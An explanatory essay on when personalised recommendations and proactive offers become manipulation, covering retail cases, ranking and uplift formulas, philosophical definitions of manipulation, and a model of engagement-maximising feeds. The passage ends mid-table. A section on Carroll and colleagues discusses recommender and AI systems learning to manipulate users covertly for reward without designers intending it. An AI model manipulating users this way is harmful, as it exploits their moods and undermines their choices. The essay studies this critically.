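# When personalised offers and recommendations become manipulation, and what they do to consumer welfare

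## How does a company predict what a customer will want and act on it first?

Personalisation means using data about a person to choose what to show or offer them. Online shops, video apps, social networks and delivery services do this with recommender systems, software that scores and ranks products or content for each user. Many also make proactive offers, which means they predict what someone will want or accept and send an unrequested coupon, message or suggestion. This can save customers time and bring them things they are glad to have, and field experiments have measured some of these benefits. It can also become manipulation, a wrongful kind of influence whose definition philosophers dispute. The same systems can produce both outcomes, and retailers began building them more than twenty years ago.

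### Two early retail cases

The American chain Target hired the statistician Andrew Pole in 2002. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, reported from interviews with Pole that the marketing department wanted a list of customers in their second trimester of pregnancy, so that Target could reach them before other retailers did. Shopping habits are easier to change around the birth of a child, and because American birth records are usually public, retailers send new parents many offers as soon as the baby arrives.

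Target used a Guest ID number to link each shopper's card payments, coupons, survey answers, opened emails and website visits. To find signs of pregnancy in those records, Pole studied women who had disclosed their due dates on Target's baby-shower registry. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used about 25 such products to give every shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date, so that Target could time its coupons. Some women reacted badly to the test mailings, so the marketers put lawn mowers and wineglasses next to the nappies to make the selection look random. An unnamed executive told Duhigg that this worked "as long as we don't spook her".

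The best-known part of the story is the least well supported. Duhigg, citing an unnamed employee, writes that a man complained at a store near Minneapolis about baby coupons Target had sent his teenage daughter, then apologised some days later because she turned out to be pregnant. Eric Siegel, who ran the 2010 conference where Pole publicly presented the pregnancy project, argues in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (Machine Learning Times) that nothing connects the girl's mailer to the model, and that Target's habit of disguising such mailers makes a connection less likely. An essay in the AI Incident Database, *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), adds that coupons mailed at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, and that one correct guess cannot establish a model's accuracy. The only probability in Duhigg's article, 87 per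 cent, is for an imaginary shopper. Target told Duhigg that almost all of the statements put to it contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify them. There is good evidence that the project existed, but how often the score was right and how much it added to sales remain unknown.

Amazon has patented a way to start shipping goods before a customer orders them. *Method and system for anticipatory package shipping* (Lakshman, McKenna and colleagues, 2011) describes packing goods, sending them towards a geographical area without a complete address, and filling in the address on the way. The first application dates from December 2004, according to the European Patent Office's record of *Method and system for anticipatory package shipping* (2013), although the press treated the idea as new when a second patent followed in December 2013. The forecast uses signals such as past orders, searches,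 wish lists, the contents of the shopping cart and how long a cursor hovers over an item, according to Reuters Events' *Amazon Looks To Ship Stuff Before You Order It*. Customers usually still order before a parcel reaches them, so the forecast only shortens the delivery. The exception is a parcel that nobody orders, which Amazon could let a customer have at a discount or as a gift to avoid an expensive return, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Amazon ship items before you've even purchased them?* reported. Amazon had not said whether it ever used the technique, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon patents ‘anticipatory shipping’*.

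### From data to a ranked list

The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, so readers can trace a current system from start to finish. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent engagement (observed use, such as clicks, viewing time, return visits or purchases) and the list of accounts they follow. It collects candidate posts from those accounts and finds others by turning the user and every post into strings of numbers and looking for close matches. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering and blocking the author. The software combines the 15 predictions into one score, lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

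The score itself is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ = Σ wᵢPᵢ

The letter i numbers the actions. Pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on seeing this item. The weight wᵢ sets how much that action counts, and Σ means "add these up". On X, likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that a formula in leaked TikTok documents has the same form, adding the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to a weighted forecast of playing time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats such a combination as typical, usually with further signals such as the credibility of the source.

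Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the version of the algorithm that Twitter (now X) released in 2023 counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply. Those two actions give it a score of 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077. A second post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28. The second post ranks higher, though it is only a fifth as likely to be liked.

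Milli and colleagues found that employees usually pick these numbers using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. The choice involves a trade-off. A like is better evidence than a click that someone values an item, because people also click on things that disappoint them. But clicks and views are far more plentiful, which makes predictions steadier. Netflix moved from ratings towards viewing for that reason.

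Drawing on their work building a recommender for online retailers, Morzy, Sobieraj and Sikora (2024) explain in *Nie pozwól algorytmom rządzić twoim koszykiem* ("Don't let algorithms rule your basket") that what shops call "relevance" usually combines how well a product fits the query with stock levels, profit margin and the customer's probability of buying. Business rules then adjust the list. They can, for example, keep alcohol away from minors or promote one supplier's goods when the shop stocks cheaper substitutes.

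### Choosing the moment and the channel

When a customer types a search, the company responds to a request, and the customer can check the results against it. Morzy and colleagues describe a recommendation as a search that the seller starts. The seller therefore supplies both the query and the results. A feed falls between a search and a recommendation, since the user has opened the app but asked for nothing in particular. A push notification reaches people who have not opened the app, so the software has to determine whether, when and through what channel to interrupt them.

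*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an optimisation problem. For every combination of user, message and time, the software assigns a 1 (send) or a 0 (do not send). It chooses the values that give the highest total predicted utility within a cap on messages per user, a budget and limits on each channel. "Utility" here means engagement or long-term value to the platform. The user's interests enter mainly through the cap on messages.

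ByteDance has gone beyond fixed schedules for notifications on Douyin, its Chinese video app with more than a billion users. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether to send a notification now and when to consider the next one. It aims to maximise r⁺ − λr⁻, where r⁺ records that the user became active in the app, r⁻ records a bad reaction such as switching notifications off, and λ sets how heavily the bad reaction counts. Operators can change λ without retraining the model. In a 14-day A/B test against Douyin's previous system, users' active days rose by 0.28 per cent and the number of people who revoked permission for notifications fell by 1.9 per cent. Better timing can thus bring more visits with less annoyance, but the formula does not measure whether a visit was worth the user's time. The software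 also became more likely, later in the evening, to notify habitual users who had not yet opened the app that day. These users may have forgotten about the app or may have been trying to stay away from it.

The company logs everything it sends and whether each customer responds, and engineers train the next model on that log. Douyin's system learned from more than six months of such records. The log shows how people reacted to what the old system sent them, but contains little about what they would have done if they had received something else or nothing.

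### Who will buy, and whom an offer will sway

A click on a recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation caused it, and this matters for profit as well as for welfare. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give the example of a shopper who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The click counts as a success for the recommender, though the shopper might well have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers studied the browsing of 2.1 million Amazon visitors over nine months, looking for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the items recommended beside them stayed flat. Because demand for the recommended item was steady, they could attribute any extra clicks from the first product to the recommendation. Across more than 4,000 such products, at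 least 75 per cent of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The data are from 2013 and 2014 and cover page views rather than purchases.

Marketers call the effect uplift:

Uplift = P(purchase with the offer) − P(purchase without the offer)

One customer might buy with probability 0.60 given a coupon and 0.58 without it, and another with probability 0.15 and 0.05. A company that ranks customers by likelihood of purchase would choose the first, but ranking them by uplift, the increase in that likelihood caused by the coupon, favours the second, whose uplift is five times as large. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the coupon, so the cleanest way to estimate uplift is to withhold it from a random holdout group and compare their purchases with those of customers who receive it. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for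 Coupons Marketing* (2026) describes software that divides the uplift from each possible coupon value by the coupon's expected cost, then issues the coupon with the best ratio if that ratio clears a threshold.

Measured this way, the effect of a campaign can be much smaller than its clicks suggest. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a trial on 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. Software chose the wording, timing and channel of messages for 90 per cent of them, and the rest got the company's standard messages. During the first four months, days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65 per cent. Days with a conversion, the step at the purchase end of the process, rose by 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. All three researchers work for the software's vendor, which makes the small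 rise in conversions more believable.

Uplift is the better measure of how an offer changes what people buy, but it doesn't measure whether the offer did the customer any good. Two people might each become ten percentage points more likely to buy after a message. One had never heard of a product that solves a problem she has. The other had resolved to stop buying something, and the message arrived late on a bad evening. A more precise estimate of uplift wouldn't distinguish the person who was informed from the person who was tempted, because they differ in why they bought and how they feel about it later. Targeting by uplift may even make the problem more pressing, because it skips people whose minds are made up and selects those a message can sway, who include both the uninformed and the easily tempted.

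### What the seller gains and what the buyer gains

Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price. Someone who would have paid up to £50 for a jacket and gets it for £40 has a surplus of £10. Consumer welfare is how well off consumers are overall, including lost time, regret and harm that the surplus on a single purchase may miss.

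Measuring "worth" requires an assumption. Under revealed preference, what people choose shows what they want, so anyone who pays £40 for the jacket must value it at £40 or more. The ranking score relies on the same assumption when it treats engagement as a sign of value. Stated preference relies on what people say they want when asked, before or after choosing. Neither is reliable alone, because people buy things by mistake or out of habit, and give survey answers that flatter them or have no consequences for them. Milli and colleagues define an item's true value as the value the user would put on it after reflection, rather than an immediate, automatic preference. By that standard a purchase can leave the buyer worse off, which strict revealed preference rules out.

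Suppose a seller can send a customer one of two offers, and the customer would buy neither product without an offer. The probability of a purchase then equals the offer's uplift. "Net value" is what the product turns out to be worth to the buyer, minus the price.

| | Purchase probability | Seller's margin | Net value to buyer | Expected profit | Expected buyer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 0.10 | £2 | £5 | £0.20 | £0.50 |
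| Offer B | 0.08 | £6 | −£3 | £0.48 | −£0.24 |

Each expected figure is the purchase probability times the amount at stake. A seller who maximises profit sends B, because it earns £480 over 1,000 customers and A earns £200. The buyers lose a total of £240 under B but would have gained £500 under A. For the seller and buyers combined, A creates £700 of value and B creates £240.

The weight on margin, rather than the forecast, tips the choice to B. A system that sent whatever the customer was most likely to buy would have chosen A. The seller would prefer B until B's purchase probability fell to about 3.3 per cent, so a rather unpopular product can still be the one the seller sends. The seller can make this choice without wishing anyone harm, because the calculation leaves out the net value to the buyer. If the seller valued each pound of that net value at 38p or more of its own profit, it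 would choose A.

Repeat business can have the same effect. If each sale of B loses the company future business worth more than £3.50 to it, even a company that cares only about money does better by offering A. This depends on buyers noticing that they did badly and being able to buy elsewhere.

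## What makes an influence manipulative?

The person who learned about a useful product and the person who gave in on a bad evening can show the same uplift. The difference between them lies in how the message worked on each, and philosophers of manipulation try to say what that difference is. They agree about Iago, who plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. They disagree about a good deal of what companies do, as four invented cases show:

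- A shop's software predicts from past orders that a customer is about to run out of dishwasher tablets and sends a reminder with a link to buy more.
- Under the heading "Recommended for you", a furniture site lists a £180 chair above a £120 chair that suits the customer equally well, because the site earns more on the dearer one.
- A betting company's software sends a free bet at 11.40 at night to a customer who has been losing for two hours.
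- A video app picks clips to maximise viewing time and starts the next one automatically, so the feed has no end.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making, and distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives people arguments or incentives and leaves the choice to them, while coercion removes every acceptable option but one. A manager who wants car salespeople to work late can persuade them by arguing that summer evenings bring more customers or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who goes home. In both cases, the staff know what the manager is doing and take it into account. Manipulation interferes with how they make up their minds. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as the tendency to follow the crowd,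 and often choose their targets carefully, but the definition requires neither.

Susser and colleagues base much of their argument on two stories about martinis. In the first, friends display fine martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. The drinker sees what the friends are doing and has one anyway. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because giving in to an open temptation is still one's own decision. In the second, friends who know that the drinker worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober that evening without knowing why the articles appeared. Susser and colleagues argue that this is manipulation, even though the drinker agrees that staying sober was the better choice.

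Nobody knows every influence on their purchases, so "hidden" has to mean more than unnoticed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises this objection by asking whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can guess that health officials put the pictures there to inform and disgust them, and that rough understanding is enough. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. The test is whether people's usually reliable assumptions about the purpose of a message still hold. Much harmless influence passes this test even though it goes unnoticed. Shoppers may never notice that a clear typeface made it easier to order, but the reason for it wouldn't surprise them.

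### Guilt trips

Guilt trips are a harder case for this definition. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels the trip. He hides nothing, yet most people would call this manipulative. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes a marketing expert who sees more and more online adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt that she should stay childless.

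Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure of this kind is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the person has simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the daughter well. Her father did not coerce her, because she could have gone to New York, and saying that she acted on a bad reason leaves out what he did to bring that about.

Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has behaved in the same way. Victims would then seem partly at fault for not noticing, and governments might train consumers to be alert when they ought to restrain sellers. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separating manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable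 person should expect to manipulate people. The flattery remains a manipulative practice even when one buyer sees through it. Manipulative practice is also the more useful notion for judging companies, since nobody can check what millions of recipients noticed.

### Reflection, norms and reasons

Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation (*The Ethics of Influence*, 2016, quoted by Susser and colleagues). This definition does not mention hiddenness. It can cover guilt trips, and it allows for degrees of manipulation. Its weakness is that "sufficiently" requires a judgement about how much reflection an influencer owes someone. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues point out that a justified trick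 presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it was not manipulation.

Robert Noggle proposed a more detailed standard in 1996. On his account, beliefs should be true, desires should follow what a person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of these away from its norm by deceiving, tempting or inciting someone. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, stresses that the norms are the manipulator's own. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener feels as sad as the facts warrant, is not necessarily manipulating anyone.

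Noggle's account therefore depends heavily on the influencer's sincerity. In Barnhill's example, a father believes that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so he is not manipulative under Noggle's test. Neither is a marketer who honestly thinks that everyone needs the product. For this reason, Barnhill changes the test to measure the influence against what is actually in the target's interest.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the person no reasons at all. In Klenk's *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him, even though he has good reason to sleep. A homeowner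 who bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will warm to the house, another of Barnhill's examples, is also manipulating them. The definition is very broad, since it requires no secrecy, deceit or harm. Klenk accepts this by treating "manipulative" as a description that leaves open whether the act was wrong. Parents often have to influence small children in this way.

### Autonomy and timing

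Graff asks how online influence affects autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives, rather than whether it counts as "manipulation". Autonomy in this sense requires that people can act for good reasons and that the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments and plans. Online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts either condition at risk and the company could have refrained.

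Graff's example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her social network shows her photographs of friends at parties until she feels that her life is dull, then shows her an advert for concert tickets, and she buys two. Wanting to go out more can be a good reason to go to a concert, but the network gave that reason extra weight by producing a passing mood, and it pulled her away from a plan she had chosen. A notice explaining why she saw the advert would help with the first condition but do little for the second. One concert hardly matters to her autonomy, but she is harmed when this happens evening after evening, until she doubts that she is someone who learns languages.

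Chen and Miotto also discuss passing moods in *Manipulation, Real-Time Profiling, and their Wrongs*. Traditional profiling sorts people by fairly stable interests, while real-time profiling works out someone's present state, such as stress, hunger or drunkenness, and uses it to influence what they do next. Chen and Miotto compare this to the behaviour of a husband, Phil, who wants his wife Claire to pay more of the household bills. He knows that she agrees to things when she is relaxed and well fed, so he gives her a spa voucher and cooks her favourite meal before making his proposal. He doesn't lie to her or pressure her.

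Chen and Miotto find two wrongs in this. The first is "psychological hijacking", in which someone uses another person's state of mind to carry out a plan made mainly for their own benefit. This can happen even when the person being used is reasoning well. Chen and Miotto imagine a search engine designed to polarise an election by showing voters strong evidence for their preferred candidate when they are calm enough to weigh it. The example counts against Sunstein's definition because the search engine engages the voters' reflection and uses it against them.

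They call the second a "gateway wrong" because the profiler, by turning a mood into a vulnerability, makes further wrongs such as overcharging or discrimination easier. Friendship also makes people vulnerable to each other, but only as a by-product, whereas the profiler's method depends on creating vulnerability. A social network that used the same data to guide a distressed user towards professional help would still have to justify doing so, but it could.

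### The four cases compared

The table applies these philosophers' definitions to four cases that none of them judged in exactly this form. For Graff's account, "yes" means that the influence is wrongful, because Graff takes no position on whether to call it manipulation.

| Account | Reminder | Dearer chair first | Late-night free bet | Endless feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless the site discloses its reason | Yes, if the company conceals what triggered it | Doubtful, since users know the aim |
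| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Somewhat | Yes | Largely |
| Faulty belief, desire or emotion (Noggle) | No, if accurate | Yes, if the seller knows the cheaper chair is as good | Yes, if the sender thinks betting on is unwise | Depends on what the designers believe |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends on why the shop chose it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk to autonomy (Graff) | No | Slight | Yes, especially if repeated | Yes, over time |
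| Hijacking a momentary state (Chen and Miotto) | No | No, though manipulative in another way | Yes | Yes, if it tracks mood |

The reminder gives the customer a reason to buy, since the tablets are running out, so most of the accounts do not count it as manipulative. Klenk's verdict depends on how the shop chose the message. He discusses the push messages of the meditation app Headspace and asks whether the designers would have sent them even if the messages had shown users no reason to meditate. By his definition, a "yes" makes the messages manipulative. (He writes "no", which looks like a slip.) A shop that tests twenty messages and keeps whichever sells most is therefore manipulating its customers, even if the winner is an accurate reminder. Klenk accepts this because the shop is still choosing for effectiveness, even if showing people reasons happens to be the most effective method.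 It would be absurd to fault the shop for telling customers just what an honest friend would have told them, so his conclusion makes sense only because he does not treat manipulation as automatically blameworthy.

The furniture site has to list some chair first, so it cannot avoid influencing customers in some way. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum find it "plausibly manipulative" for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this uses a bias people are not aware of, though the benefit may justify it. The furniture site uses the same bias with less justification, and its heading "Recommended for you" suggests that the order reflects what suits the customer. A notice that the site sorts by its own profit would correct that impression. It would not change Klenk's verdict, because a chair's position on a page does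 not show anyone a reason to buy it. For Graff, presenting something as a reason when it is not one does count against the site, but a single chair has little to do with the course of a person's life.

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the late-night bet, but the case also shows where they differ about the remedy. Suppose the message read, "You have lost £80 since 9.30, so here is a free bet." The company now hides nothing, so the objection to hidden influence disappears or becomes much weaker. The other objections remain, because the offer still arrives when the customer is least able to think it over, feeds a wish to win the money back, and uses a bad evening for the company's benefit. Anyone who thinks the franker message is no better has a reason to reject the view that hiddenness is what mainly makes the offer manipulative.

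The accounts disagree most about the video feed. Users broadly know that the app is designed to keep them watching, although they may not know which of their weaknesses it exploits. Its designers may sincerely believe that people who keep watching are enjoying it, in which case the feed would not be manipulative on Noggle's account. It fares worse under Sunstein's definition, because automatic play removes the pause after each clip when users could ask whether to go on. Graff's objection becomes stronger with repetition. Accounts based on a concealed act or a bad motive are hard to apply to the feed, because its effect builds up over months and nobody needs to have planned it.

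### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Most accounts of manipulation require an intention, and Graff's variation on the story of Alice shows why. Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert just when the party photographs have made her feel insecure. He has not manipulated her, because he didn't know she felt that way. The social network's software reaches her at the same moment because people like her tend to click then. That seems worse, but it is hard to say who intended it. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, and companies control their public statements too tightly for these to be good evidence. Perhaps no employee foresaw the effect. The idea that an algorithm has intentions is even more controversial. Graff concludes that critics should stop relying on intention.

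Klenk instead lowers the requirement, and argues that software that maximises engagement has an aim, and that this intention-like state is enough for careless influence. This aim also displaces the aim of revealing reasons, because software that shows people reasons only when this raises clicks is still optimising for clicks. The argument fits the formula behind X's feed reasonably well, since that formula has no term for whether the user can see a good reason to read a post.

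Klenk goes further and suggests that software may be unable to avoid manipulating people, because it works from correlations, such as the one between being in one's late twenties and liking travel, and so cannot grasp what a reason is or aim to reveal one. This argument is weaker now that language models can set out the case for and against a purchase in detail, and a company could reward them for doing so. Whether the models grasp reasons matters less to the customer than whether the company has them give reasons.

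In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk focuses on the person being influenced and argues that their behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would have the same complaint if Iago had turned out to be a robot. We therefore don't need to know the manipulator's state of mind, but we do need to know what customers are entitled to. The original disagreement about the chair site was roughly over whether it commits an injustice, so this account leaves that question open.

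*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of the paths from the system's action to its reward. If one of these paths runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. It may still fail to act on the incentive if it lacks the data or ability.

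Intent, as Carroll and colleagues use the word, implies nothing about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. One definition they review, by Ashton, has four conditions, and software that sends free bets could meet all of them:

1. The system had alternatives. It could have sent nothing, or waited until morning.
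2. It can observe the result, which here is a new deposit.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result. A model that predicts the offer's uplift does this.
4. The result is good for the system, because deposits raise its score.

The software thus intends the deposit in Ashton's sense, even if nobody at the company decided to pursue customers who are losing. This does not mean the software intends to exploit their distress. "Has been losing" may be one input among hundreds, useful only because it improves the forecast.

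The other two parts, covertness and harm, also raise difficulties. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but people can be unaware of how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or that it exists, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance counts. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which for a feed could be a chronological list, a rival's app or no app at all. They settle on no single definition, but conclude that nobody can rule out systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. As partial evidence, they note that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that the software had learned to favour them, though the supply of and demand for such posts also play a part.

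A proposal by Jessica Pepp and co-authors, which Graff discusses, does not rely on intentions. Something a person or machine does can be manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps to explain why it happens. Brandon would have sent his invitation whatever Alice's mood, whereas the advert appeared when it did because adverts work at such moments. Graff objects that engineers often cannot explain the output of a neural network. In commercial practice, though, the relevant explanation is often easy to find. A company that ran an A/B test and kept the version that sold more knows why that version is on the screen, even if it does not know why customers responded.

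This also narrows the gap in responsibility. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, much as negligence law attributes responsibility for harm. Graff likewise compares a platform to a housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants. Ignorance may excuse the betting company in the first week, but once its own reports show that late offers work best on people who are losing, it is choosing to leave the software unchanged.

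### Is this just advertising?

A sceptic can accept most of this but question whether any of it is new. Shops have always put more expensive goods at eye level, and perfume adverts have never relied on arguments. Defenders of advertising, whose case Susser and colleagues summarise, add that it tells people what is for sale and helps supply meet demand. Personalised adverts should do this better, since fewer of them go to people with no use for the product. Shoppers were not fully rational before personalisation either. Against accounts like Graff's, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argue that accidental features of people's surroundings lead them away from reason all the time. The measured effects on purchases can also be small, as in the delivery-app trial described earlier.

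One reply is that some traditional advertising was also manipulative, so showing that an online offer resembles it does not show that the offer is acceptable. In 1957, Vance Packard accused advertisers of exploiting "hidden weaknesses and frailties". Klenk counts as manipulative a detergent advert whose makers do not care whether the product cleans any better than its rivals.

Other replies point to what the seller now knows and when the seller can act on it. A billboard reaches only the people who pass it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes how a digital service sends messages unprompted, learns from each response and can appear when a particular person is most likely to give in. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, write of "billboards that follow us around" and change according to who is looking. The evidence that companies use this power to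 its limit is weaker. A widely cited Facebook document, leaked in 2017, described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied using this to target adverts. The document is evidence that Facebook could detect these feelings, but the claim that it exploited them is inferred from its incentives.

Chen and Miotto concede that real-time profiling is no different in kind from what Phil did to Claire. It differs in reach, because the profiler is present whenever the phone is and may know a person's state better than the person does. This concession seems right, and it partly supports the sceptic, because if personalisation has not created a new kind of wrong, nobody should presume that an offer is manipulative just because software chose it. But a difference of degree can still matter. Graff argues in reply to Nys and Engelen that autonomy comes in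 degrees, and that a system that seeks out individual weaknesses adds to the risks of ordinary life. Small average effects do not show that the difference is unimportant, since an average can hide a large effect on a few people.

Personalised marketing is also harder for people to object to. Everybody in town sees the same poster, so a misleading one attracts complaints, but the customer who got the free bet at 11.40 cannot know that customers who were winning did not get one. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Lauren Willis's point that a company which personalises its marketing may generate so many versions that it cannot monitor them or recover them afterwards.

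### Manipulation, exploitation and harm

Any one of these three words can apply without the others, though people often use them for the same complaint. By the hidden-influence definition, the friends who posted the calorie articles manipulated the drinker, but they did not damage the drinker's health or finances. A seller can harm a customer without manipulating anyone, for example by selling an accurately described chair to a buyer who wants it and whose back it then injures. In the earlier example, buyers lost money on Offer B, but whether the seller manipulated them depends on how it got them to accept.

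Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness or situation, and it can be completely open. Suppose the only pharmacy open at night doubles the price of a painkiller. The price is on the shelf, and the customer understands why it is so high. The pharmacy has exploited the customer, even though the customer is no worse off than if it had been shut. A company can do something similar with data. Chen and Miotto cite reports that Uber could detect how drunk a passenger was and how much battery their phone had left, and could use this to charge more. If the app concealed the reason for the fare, the exploitation would also be hidden.

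An attempt to manipulate someone can also be wrong when it fails. Chen and Miotto consider a person whose phone uses real-time profiling to prompt a bet at a sports event, and who resists. Arguably the prompt did this person no harm, but it still created an opportunity for them to act against their own interests, and the company had no good justification for that. By the same reasoning, the company that sent the free bet is not excused by showing that the customer ignored it or happened to win.

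The feed raises the opposite difficulty, because each instance of harm is so slight. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who didn't do their laundry because they stayed on a platform longer than they wanted. One such evening wouldn't justify a complaint, but the time can add up to years. Whether that time counts as a loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done with it and on whether they wanted to stop.

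## Why can maximising engagement leave users worse off?

A video app company can see how long its users stay, but not whether they wanted to stop or what they would otherwise have done with their evening. It usually treats a long stay as a sign that they liked what they saw. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this inference can fail even when a company wants only to make its users happy.

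A guest at a party sits next to a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been kind. A host who looks only at how much people eat cannot tell these cases apart, and a more generous host leaves the guest with the chips worse off.

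Platforms have more room to make this mistake than hosts do. Their engineers can choose from an immense range of content and adjust the selection until it holds people's attention. Platforms also have little or no data on how much their content benefits people, whereas a restaurant at least knows the nutritional content of its dishes.

### Two systems and two feeds

In the model, each user has two ways of deciding. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the user decides whether to stay by using system 2, which takes future consequences into account. Users also rely on system 2 to decide whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

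An example that leaves out part of the model shows the main problem. After each item, the user continues on impulse with probability p and otherwise leaves, so the average session is 1/(1 − p) items long. The time each item takes would be worth 1 to the user elsewhere, so the net gain from an item is its value minus 1.

| | Value per item | p | Average items per session | Net gain per item | Net gain per session |
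|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Feed B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |

A company that compared these feeds in an A/B test would find five times as much engagement on Feed B and adopt it. The items on Feed B are mildly enjoyable, but worth less to the user than whatever they would otherwise be doing. Advertising revenue would give the company another reason to choose B, but someone who wrote a free browser plug-in to improve the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in could learn only from users' behaviour.

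Users who foresaw all this would never open Feed B. The loss therefore falls on people who misjudge the feed or who land in it without choosing to, for example through a video embedded on another site.

### The full model

The full model also allows for the point at which people have had enough. It has four main variables:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user is still interested.
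- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "span".
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user carries on automatically. They call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them gives the user nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

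Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net gain would be negative, system 2 does not open the app, so session length and net gain are both zero. The platform can observe session length but not net gain. Sessions may become longer because q has risen, which is good for the user as long as v̄ is greater than W. They may also become longer because p has risen, which is bad for the user if nothing else changes. The platform cannot tell from the user's behaviour during a session whether q or p has risen.

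Suppose that v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that engineers gradually make the content more moreish:

| p | Average items per session | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
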